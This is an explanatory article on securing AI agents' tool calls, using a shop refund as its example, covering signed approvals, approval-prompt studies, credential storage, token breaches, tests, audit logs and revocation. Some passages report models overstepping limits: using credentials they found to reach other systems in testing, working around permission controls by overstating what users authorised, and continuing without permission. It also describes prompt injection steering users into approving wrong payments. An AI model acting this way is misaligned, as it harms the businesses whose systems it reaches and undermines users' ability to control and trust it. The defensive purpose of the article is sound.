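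An approval prompt for a refund needs a separate line warning that the refund can't be reversed. As of March 2026, no client displayed a tool's annotations in its approval prompts, according to Model Context Protocol.

A call can also look harmless on its own but be a problem when combined with earlier ones. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes an experiment in which 80 volunteers made 960 decisions using four screens. The simplest was a conventional prompt, and the second added the call's arguments. The other two also included the policy and the agent's earlier actions, arranged either chronologically or around their combined consequence. At the shop, the last kind of screen might show Dana that this is the third refund on order 1042 today and brings the total refunded to 120 dollars, the full price.

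### An approval that covers only one call

In a simple set-up, Dana clicks a button to approve a refund and the client sends the call. The tool server receives the same request whether or not she clicked, so a faulty client, or another program with her token, can send it without asking her. To prevent this, the program that carries out the refund has to check the approval itself. The approval must also specify the exact operation and arguments, expire, and work only a set number of times.

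Yu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *SUDP*, propose a protocol with these properties, the Secret-Use Delegation Protocol. A program called the custodian keeps the credential and uses it on the agent's behalf, so the agent never receives it. The shop's tool server could be the custodian, since it already holds the credential for the payment service. Dana's refund would then work as follows:

1. The agent proposes the refund. Software outside the model converts the proposal into a standard record, o, which contains the operation, its arguments, who may carry it out, when the approval expires and how many times it may run.
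2. The tool server sends o to Dana's device with r, a random value that works once and expires within minutes.
3. A trusted program on the device displays o. If Dana approves, her passkey, a signing key that never leaves the device, signs the value β = H(label ‖ r ‖ H(o)). Here H is a hash function, ‖ joins values together, and the label states the purpose of the signature.
4. The tool server marks r as used, checks the expiry time, calculates β again from the record it received, and checks Dana's signature against the result.
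5. If the signature is valid, the tool server calls the payment service and returns only the result to the agent.

Dana's approval also supplies a key that the custodian needs to decrypt the credential. So a thief who copied the custodian's stored data couldn't use the credential without her approval.

Suppose that Dana approves 40 dollars on order 1042 and something changes before the refund runs:

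| Change after approval | Result |
|---|---|
| The amount becomes 150 dollars | The hash changes, so the signature check fails and the tool server refuses |
| The amount becomes 30 dollars | The tool server refuses for the same reason, and the agent must ask again |
| The agent submits the approval twice | The tool server refuses the second attempt because r is used up |
| The agent waits an hour | The tool server refuses because the approval has expired |
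| A colleague refunds the whole order first | The signature is still valid, so only a new check of the order can stop the refund |

The last case is an example of a general problem with delayed actions. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* gives the example of a message that waits in a queue while the recipient's contact details change. A signature protects what Dana approved from being altered, but the facts she relied on can still change, so the tool server should repeat its policy check immediately before it pays.

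Because the value is single-use, the client can't submit the same approval again if the connection fails after the refund runs. It can still use the `refund_key` to retrieve the first result, which needs no new approval because no more money moves.

SUDP's guarantee holds only if the record includes every argument that affects the refund, the screen displays the record faithfully, and all the software encodes it in the same standard form. Yu and colleagues prove the main security properties under these assumptions. In their test, the protocol added 0.76 milliseconds to a call, not counting the time a person needs to read the screen.

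An approval can cover more than one call. A user can sign a list of operations at once, which would suit someone with fifty refunds to process, or give standing approval for low-risk actions such as reading an inbox.

### Signed mandates in AP2

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, takes a similar approach to purchases. Its *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* defines two signed records, called mandates, of what a user has authorised. The checkout mandate shows the merchant which goods the agent may buy. The payment mandate shows the companies handling the payment how much the agent may pay, to whom and by what method.

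The merchant first signs the final basket, and both mandates include a hash of it. If the price changes after the user approves, the hashes no longer match and the purchase fails. A language model must not control the approval screen, and ordinary code must verify the mandates. AP2 makes the expiry time optional, but every SUDP record has one.

AP2 defines no other mandates, and its payment mandate names the merchant as the recipient. Dana's refund sends money in the other direction, so the shop would need to define its own mandate.

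AP2 is also still under development. Version 0.2 dates from April 2026, and Google has donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys. The FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* describes AP2 as a starting point that the alliance's payments group will evaluate and develop. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (September 2026), the alliance's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, listed a way for merchants and banks to verify an agent's authority among the work still to be done.

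In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) built their own deployment of AP2 because they found no complete public one to test. They identified 48 threats, rated eight high-risk in at least one type of deployment, and demonstrated attacks covering all eight. An attacker can lead the user to sign the wrong purchase by changing the product data, tool results or messages that the agent reads, and so may not need to forge a signature. SUDP has the same limitation. If the customer's note led the model to propose 150 dollars and Dana approved without noticing, her signature would still be genuine.

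### Approval when Dana is away

If Dana is away from her computer, SUDP lets her approve the action on her phone. The phone encrypts the signed approval so that only the custodian can read it, even if the agent's server passes it on. The phone must first confirm that the encryption key belongs to the custodian, because an attacker who substituted another key could read the approval and the unlocking key inside it. In Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), an OpenID standard that works similarly, the client asks the authorisation server for approval, and the server contacts the user on a separate device.

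If nobody can reach Dana, the agent needs conditions that she approved beforehand. AP2 provides for this through an open mandate, for example to buy a pair of shoes if the price falls below 100 dollars. It works in three steps:

1. The user signs limits on the goods, merchants and amount. The mandate includes the agent's public key, so another agent can't use it.
2. When the agent finds a suitable purchase, it signs a closed mandate for that exact purchase with its own key.
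3. The merchant and the payment companies check the closed mandate against the user's limits. If the merchant can't tell whether the purchase meets them, it can require the user to return and approve it.

Dana could authorise the agent, until Friday, to refund up to 40 dollars on order 1042 once the warehouse records the return. If the agent later proposed 55 dollars, the refund would wait for her approval. If she hadn't answered by Friday, the request should lapse rather than count as approved.

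### Where the 93 per cent figure comes from

All these designs depend on Dana reading the screen, and one statistic seems to suggest that people don't. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users of the coding agent approved 93 per cent of permission prompts, a figure that Parkinson and colleagues cite in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*. Anthropic's article doesn't give the number of users, the period or the share of requests that were harmful. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gave a higher figure, 97 per cent.

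An approval rate above 90 per cent could reflect good judgement, inattention or a mixture of the two, so neither figure shows that users were careless. If 95 of every 100 requests are proper, a perfect reviewer would approve 95, and someone who never read the prompts would approve all 100. To distinguish good judgement from inattention, researchers need to know how often people approve harmful requests.

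According to the August article, users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, although many may have done so because they preferred a different approach. Users also seem to find prompts a burden, since a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts turned off, and 62 per cent of users had at some point bypassed them or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

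### Whether people notice a harmful request

Anthropic also tested this directly in a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, who were not told which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. Anthropic's automatic classifier, a language model that judges each action, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

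People became less careful as sessions went on, blocking about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

The study is limited because Anthropic was testing its own product and the testers worked in an artificial environment where a mistake couldn't damage anything of theirs. Dana might do better than the testers, since a refund amount is easier to read than a shell command. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomised when the dangerous prompt appeared, so part of the decline could reflect differences between testers. Still, a detection rate of 13.6 per cent is low enough that the shop shouldn't rely on an ordinary prompt as its main safeguard.

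The result also fits older research on computer security warnings. *Are You Sure?* (2026), which tested three kinds of warning about agents with 303 people, cites earlier findings that users often ignore static notices.

### Fewer prompts or a person at the irreversible step

These results support asking less often and relying more on automatic limits. Setting narrow permissions and prompting users for every extension shifts the work to them. Parkinson and colleagues observe that users are likely to approve broad increases to get on with their task. In August 2026 Anthropic made the classifier the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans, so most calls no longer prompt the user.

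The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. This makes it less likely that the agent's arguments, or text planted in a result, will lead it to allow a call. In tests reported in March, it wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary calls and missed about nine (17 per cent) of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had already approved. At the shop, a similar mistake would be to treat "sort out order 1042" as approval of a refund.

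Evidence from real use also favours the classifier, though less clearly. Among sessions that Anthropic had flagged for safety review, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the classifier. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

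The case for human approval is strongest when nobody can undo a mistake. Dana may know something no program can look up, such as that the customer phoned to ask for a replacement instead. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Shikiar wants every transaction to be traceable to a person who can withdraw the agent's authority. Signed limits could provide this without asking the person to approve each purchase.

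The two positions are compatible if people pay more attention to rare prompts. However, Anthropic's testers missed about 83 per cent of dangerous commands even early in a session, so making prompts rarer isn't enough. For an irreversible refund, the shop could ask Dana to type the amount instead of clicking a button. If the pending call were for 150 dollars and she typed 40, the tool server would refuse the call even if she hadn't noticed the difference. Typing the amount takes a few extra seconds, which is reasonable only if the shop asks rarely.

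### Which calls to refer

The shop can decide by asking these questions in order:

1. Does a policy forbid the call? If so, refuse it, or refer it to someone with the authority to make an exception. Dana must not be able to approve her way past her own limit.
2. Can the shop fully undo the call, or does it change and disclose nothing? If so, run it and keep a record.
3. Can software match every important argument to a value or limit that the user set outside the model's control? If so, run it.
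4. If none of these applies, ask the user.

For order 1042, the rule gives these results:

| Proposed call | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the order for Dana | Run | It changes nothing and shows her only what she may see |
| Refund 40 dollars, which Dana entered in the shop's own form | Run | Software can match the amount and order to her entry |
| Refund 40 dollars, which Dana requested in a chat message | Ask Dana | Only the model has interpreted her request |
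| Refund 150 dollars, an amount from the customer's note | Ask Dana | An outsider supplied the amount |
| Refund 400 dollars | Refuse, or refer to a manager | It exceeds Dana's limit of 200 dollars |

If the third row produces dozens of prompts a day, the shop should have employees enter refunds in the form, so software can check the routine ones and Dana sees only the exceptions.

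## Storing credentials, testing the set-up and withdrawing access

Every check described so far works only if no stranger has the shop's credentials. Dana's client holds her access token and probably a refresh token, and the tool server holds the shop's credential for the payment service. The language model does not need any of these tokens or credentials.

### Keeping secrets out of the model's input

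The client should add the credential to the request header after the model has written the call. If `issue_refund` instead had an `api_key` argument for the model to fill in, the key would have to be in the model's input, where a prompt injection could leak it, as with the `refund_key`. The key would also appear in the conversation history and in any log of tool calls. Auth0, which sells sign-in software, ranks having the model supply the key as the worst of the options it compares.

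Secrets can also reach the model by accident. Aembit, a company that sells credential management, describes an agent platform whose exception handler (the code that deals with failures) exposed an internal token. MCP makes such leaks more serious because the client should pass tool execution errors to the model. If the payment library's error message includes the headers of the failed request, the shop's credential enters the model's input. The tool server should write its own error messages and remove credentials from its logs. To test this, a developer can give a test system a recognisable fake credential, cause failures, and search the model's input and the logs for that credential.

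### Environment variables, vaults and brokers

The tool server can get its payment credential from an environment variable, which is a setting that a program receives when it starts, or from a vault, a separate service that stores secrets in encrypted form and releases them to programs that prove their identity. Another option is a broker, which keeps the secret and makes the call itself, so the requesting program receives only the result. The custodian in SUDP is a broker, and the shop's tool server acts as one for Dana's agent.

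| | Environment variable | Vault | Broker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read the secret | Any code in the program that uses it | The same code, once it has fetched the secret | Only the broker |
| What an intruder in that program can do | Copy the secret and use it elsewhere | The same, though the vault can record each release | Send calls through the broker until someone stops the intrusion |
| How the shop replaces the secret | Changes the setting and restarts each program | Changes it once, and programs fetch the new one | Changes it once |
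| Main weakness | Copies spread to other machines and settings pages | The program needs a credential for the vault | One break-in exposes every secret the broker keeps |

An environment variable keeps a secret out of the source code, but an agent that can run commands in the same environment can usually read it. A vault helps most when the program can identify itself without a stored password. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports, for example, that HashiCorp's Vault now accepts the short-lived SPIFFE identities described earlier. A broker gives the best protection against copying, but it has to check each call because a deceived agent can still misuse it.

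In April 2026, an intruder stole some customers' environment variables from Vercel, a company that hosts web applications (Vercel, 2026). The intruder compromised Context.ai, an AI tool that a Vercel employee used, took over the employee's Google account, and from there reached Vercel's systems and decrypted the variables. Vercel lets customers mark a variable as sensitive to protect its value from being read later, but the stolen variables were not marked.

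### How long a stolen credential works

Okta's *The Secrets Agentic AI Leaves Behind* identifies two properties that make a secret dangerous: being shared (held by more than one person or in more than one place) and being static (not replaced for long periods). Many agents use shared secrets. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures in which 45.6 per cent of organisations run agents on shared API keys and only 21.9 per cent give agents their own identities.

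Suppose a thief copies a credential from Dana's computer at 10:00 on Monday, and the shop discovers the theft and revokes everything at 10:00 on Wednesday. Access tokens last an hour, and the authorisation server issued Dana's current one at 9:30. The tool server checks only a token's signature, audience, scope and expiry time, without querying the authorisation server to find out whether the token has been revoked.

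| What the thief has | When access ends | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| The access token | Monday 10:30, when it expires | 30 minutes |
| A static key | Wednesday 10:00, when the shop cancels it | 48 hours |
| The refresh token | Just before Wednesday 11:00, when the last access token expires | Almost 49 hours |
| The refresh token, with rotation | Monday 11:05 in the case below | 65 minutes |

The thief can use the refresh token to get a new access token every hour, without a client secret, because Dana's client is a public client. An access token obtained just before the shop acts on Wednesday works for almost another hour. If nobody discovered the theft, the static key could work for years.

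Under rotation, the authorisation server replaces the refresh token each time it is used. If the thief uses Dana's at 10:05, they receive an access token that lasts until 11:05. At 10:30 Dana's own client presents the old refresh token. The server detects the reuse but cannot determine which user is genuine, so it cancels the replacement too. Dana has to sign in again, and the thief loses access at 11:05. If Dana's computer stayed off, the thief could continue until Wednesday.

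Tying tokens to a key with DPoP makes a copied token useless without the key. Short lifetimes alone protect less, because a program with a copied token can issue many refunds or copy a database in 30 minutes.

### The Salesloft Drift theft

In August 2025, thieves used stolen OAuth tokens to take data from many companies at once. The tokens belonged to Drift, a website chat agent from the sales software company Salesloft. Drift's customers had connected it to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records.

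Salesloft's *Trust Center* gives the findings of Mandiant, Google's incident response firm. Between March and June 2025 the intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account, downloaded code and used the company's GitHub access tokens to look for secrets. The intruder then entered Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took the OAuth tokens for customers' integrations. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) argues that Salesloft had made its Amazon environment depend on its GitHub account by keeping deployment secrets on GitHub. CyberScoop pointed out that Salesloft's September update did not explain how the intruder entered either system.

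Google threat researchers Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the intruder exported large volumes of Salesforce data from 8 to 18 August, then searched it for passwords and keys to other systems. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, but this figure doesn't show how many lost data.

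On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens, twelve days after the first known misuse. On 28 August Google confirmed that the intruder had also used tokens from Drift's email integration to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts, and it revoked those tokens. Salesloft later replaced the client keys it managed centrally, which invalidated every affected OAuth token. But Salesloft couldn't cancel the API keys that some customers had used to connect Drift to other services, so those customers had to revoke each key at the service that issued it.

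The intruder also kept any secrets in the stolen records after access was revoked, so Larsen and colleagues told affected companies to search their own data for keys and passwords and replace any they found.

The intruder did not need to deceive Drift's language model. The customers' own defences also gave little protection, because Salesloft held their tokens. Where an agent stores tokens also matters when the shop chooses one. Example Agent is a desktop application, so Dana's tokens are on her computer. A hosted agent might keep them on the vendor's servers with every other customer's.

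### A similar theft at Klue in 2026

Klue, which sells information about business competitors, lost its customers' tokens in much the same way. Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026) says that on 11 June an intruder used a stolen GitHub token to add code to Klue's integration service, and that this code collected OAuth access and refresh tokens. Salesforce warned Klue the next day, and Klue shut down the affected programs and replaced the OAuth credentials that same morning.

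That was much faster than the response in the Drift case, but the intruder had already copied data. *Klue OAuth Breach and Salesforce Data Exfiltration* (2026), an alert from FINRA, which regulates US brokers, reports that more than a dozen organisations confirmed they were affected, including the security companies LastPass and Recorded Future. The intruder used automated scripts to take records in bulk. Expert Insights' *Klue Breach Exposes Salesforce Data* adds that the intruder used the stolen credentials to generate new Salesforce tokens, so the expiry of the original access tokens offered little protection.

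Klue has since banned personal access tokens from its GitHub organisation and moved its workflows to alternatives, including credentials that expire automatically. Limiting how much data an integration may export would be a more direct way to slow such thefts.

### Credentials that a model finds

An agent may also use a credential that nobody gave it. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, they used other organisations' publicly exposed credentials, according to OpenAI's technical report. In separate incidents reported in Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), code written by Claude obtained credentials from a security company's system and reached further infrastructure. Axios judged that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were trying to complete their assigned tests in these incidents and showed no sign of independent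 goals.

Recent system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with their models, describe related behaviour in more general terms. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Mythos 5.1 reports rare cases in which the model worked around broken permission controls, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time, compared with 0 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. But Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* notes that Astra's system card also covers outside evaluations in which the model sometimes asked for permission and continued without receiving it.

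These reports don't show how often models use credentials they find, and the incidents happened in security tests that encouraged attacks. The shop should still assume that its agent may use any credential it can read. If an administrator's key is in a file on Dana's computer, removing the key is more reliable than telling the agent to ignore it.

### Six tests, in order

Before Dana uses the agent on real orders, the shop should test it with a payment account that moves no money. The tester first confirms that a valid 40-dollar refund succeeds, because a server that rejects everything would pass most of the other tests. The tester sends calls straight to the tool server, except where the table mentions the client, because if the model doesn't propose a bad call, the test can't show whether the server would have rejected it.

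| Test | What the tester does | Result that counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No token | Calls `issue_refund` without a token | Status 401 and no refund |
| 2. Wrong audience | Uses Dana's valid token for another server | Status 401 and no refund |
| 3. Another caller | Uses a colleague's token with Dana's `refund_key` | The server finds no such key for the colleague and refuses |
| 4. Excess amount | Requests 700, 400 and 150 dollars for a 40-dollar task | The server refuses the first two, and refuses the third or holds it for approval |
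| 5. Changed definition | Adds an argument to the published definition | The client keeps the approved version and alerts a reviewer |
| 6. Revoked user | Withdraws Dana's access, then uses her unexpired token | The server refuses the call, and the authorisation server issues no new token |

The order matters because an early failure makes later results hard to interpret. If the server accepts calls without a token, a refusal in the third test isn't evidence that the server identifies callers properly. The colleague in that test needs a token with `refunds:write`, because otherwise the scope check would stop the call before the server looked up the key. A second call, from a colleague with only `orders:read`, tests the scope check and should receive status 403.

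For each refused call, the tester should also check the payment account. The test fails if the call returned an error but the refund still went through. In the sixth test, the shop may allow a short delay before the server refuses Dana's token, but it should set the maximum delay beforehand. It should also withdraw her access while an approved refund is queued, and check that the refund never runs.

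The shop should repeat the tests after each change to the tool server, the client or the sign-in system.

### What the log has to record

If a customer later disputes the refund, the shop has to find out who asked for it, which agent carried it out and whether anyone approved it. A log from a shared service account can't answer these questions. As Auth0 puts it, such a log "tells you the bot acted" but gives no information about who authorised the action. A fuller record of Dana's refund might be:

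```json
{
  "time": "2026-12-05T00:10:20Z",
  "user": "dana",
  "agent": "https://agent.example/oauth/client.json",
  "agent_instance": "desk-0417",
  "token_id": "q7Lm20",
  "tool": "issue_refund",
  "definition_hash": "sha256:9c1f...",
  "arguments": { "order_id": "1042", "amount_usd": 40, "reason": "damaged" },
  "policy_decision": "ask_user",
  "approval": { "id": "ap-5521", "approver": "dana", "outcome": "approved" },
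  "refund_id": "rf-88310",
  "previous_record": "sha256:41be..."
}
```

The tool server takes the user and agent from the verified token. The instance identifies one copy of the program, which the client ID can't do. The approval's identifier leads to the exact text that Dana saw and signed. If a rule allowed the refund without her approval, the log should record that rule instead. An investigator can use the refund number to find the same payment in the payment service's records. The log contains the token's identifier but leaves out the token and the `refund_key`, since anyone who can read the log could otherwise try to use them.

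*xChk* (MacGuire, 2026) describes an identity system that keeps similar records of human approvals. Each record contains the action and its arguments, the agent or person that proposed it, the approver, the outcome, the time, a signature and a hash of the previous record. If someone alters an old record, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next record. Someone who controls both the log and the signing key could rebuild the whole chain, so the shop should regularly copy the latest hash to a separate system. MacGuire's system can write it to a public blockchain.

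Records kept outside an intruder's reach were useful in the Drift case. The intruder deleted the query jobs used to export data, but the deletion didn't affect Salesforce's logs, so companies could still search them for signs of what had been taken.

### What stops at once and what continues

Suppose Dana leaves the support team while her agent is working. The shop can withdraw its access at several points, each with a different effect:

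| What the shop does | What stops at once | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Closes the agent | New proposals from that copy of the program | Work it has already handed to other programs |
| Cancels a task on another server | Possibly nothing | The task, if it is already under way |
| Revokes Dana's refresh token | The issue of new access tokens with it | Her current access token, until it expires |
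| Sets her limit to zero in the policy check | Every new refund that passes through the check | Other uses of her token, and refunds already sent |
| Cancels the shop's payment credential | New refunds for every employee | Refunds the payment service has already accepted |

The policy check is usually the best place to start, because it looks up Dana's limit for every call and can refuse her even while her token is valid. The tool server could also ask the authorisation server about each token, though this adds a request to every call. The shop has to cancel a static key at the service that issued it. Vercel warned its customers that deleting a project or an account was not enough, since a thief's copy of the key would still work.

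Cancelling an agent's task may not stop all of its work. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, point out that both MCP and A2A treat cancellation as a request, which may arrive too late. In their example, a controller receives confirmation of a cancellation, revokes the token and sees the agent's process exit, but a message from the agent is still in another provider's queue, and a remote worker later acts on it.

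Their remedy requires cooperation from every service that could complete the work:

1. A central ledger retires the current version of Dana's grant, so that no program can create new authority under it.
2. Each service installs a fence, a rule that refuses any operation relying on the retired version.
3. The services report what they accepted before their fences went up, and which messages they sent to one another.
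4. A verifier declares the withdrawal complete only if every service has reported and every message is accounted for. If evidence is missing, the result is "indeterminate", however long the shop waits.

In Zhu and Wang's tests, scheduled work still took effect in two runs that used only cancellation and in one that retired the grant without a fence. It was blocked in all four runs with a fence, including one after a restart. The tests used no real provider, and the method can't be used with a service that offers no way to block or query its pending work. At the shop, the main fence would be the policy check that the tool server repeats just before it pays.

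### Revoking one link in a chain of agents

Withdrawing access is harder in a chain of agents because several agents may depend on the same helper. Suppose the shop's support agent and returns agent each authorise a refund agent, which in turn authorises a tracking agent at the parcel company. The shop then withdraws only the support agent's authorisation of the refund agent.

The simplest method is to revoke everything below the withdrawn link. When someone deletes an agent, MacGuire's system revokes the agent's descendants and their API keys. Here, this would also stop the refunds that the returns agent properly requests. If the returns agent didn't exist, the refund agent and the tracking agent should both lose their authority, but a revocation confined to the shop's own records would leave the tracking agent's authority in place.

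Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose a rule that avoids both errors. They treat the agents as a graph G whose links are signed delegations. Let reach(G) be the set of agents connected by valid links to a trusted starting point, such as the shop. Withdrawing link e should revoke exactly these agents:

T = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

The backslash means "without", so T contains the agents that were connected before the withdrawal but not after it. Software can find them by tracing the graph once with the link and once without it. In the first case T is empty, because the refund agent is still connected through the returns agent. Without the returns agent, T contains the refund agent and the tracking agent.

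When the shop withdraws several links at once, the program has to remove them all from the graph before it traces the paths. For example, if the shop withdraws the support agent's link and the returns agent's link together, a program that checks each one separately finds another path both times and revokes nothing.

Liu and colleagues replayed 500 runs of workflows built with LangGraph, an agent framework. The runs came from 25 combinations of workflow and input, 13 of which had an agent with more than one source of authority. VERA preserved a shared agent's access in all 320 cases where the agent had another valid source of authority but the simpler method would have revoked its access. This confirms that the rule works as designed, though 25 combinations can't show how often businesses share agents in this way.

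The rule requires only one valid path, so an agent that needs two departments' permission would need a different rule. VERA also relies on other software to deliver revocations. Until the parcel company's server receives a revocation, it may keep accepting the tracking agent's calls, which is another reason to keep tokens short-lived.

VERA determines which agents keep their authority, but a shared agent may have unfinished work. The refund agent might have queued a refund for the support agent just before the shop withdrew the link. Under Zhu and Wang's protocol, that refund can proceed only if another current grant independently permits it and the system explicitly moves the refund to that grant. The returns agent's general permission to use the refund agent wouldn't be enough unless it covered a 40-dollar refund on order 1042.
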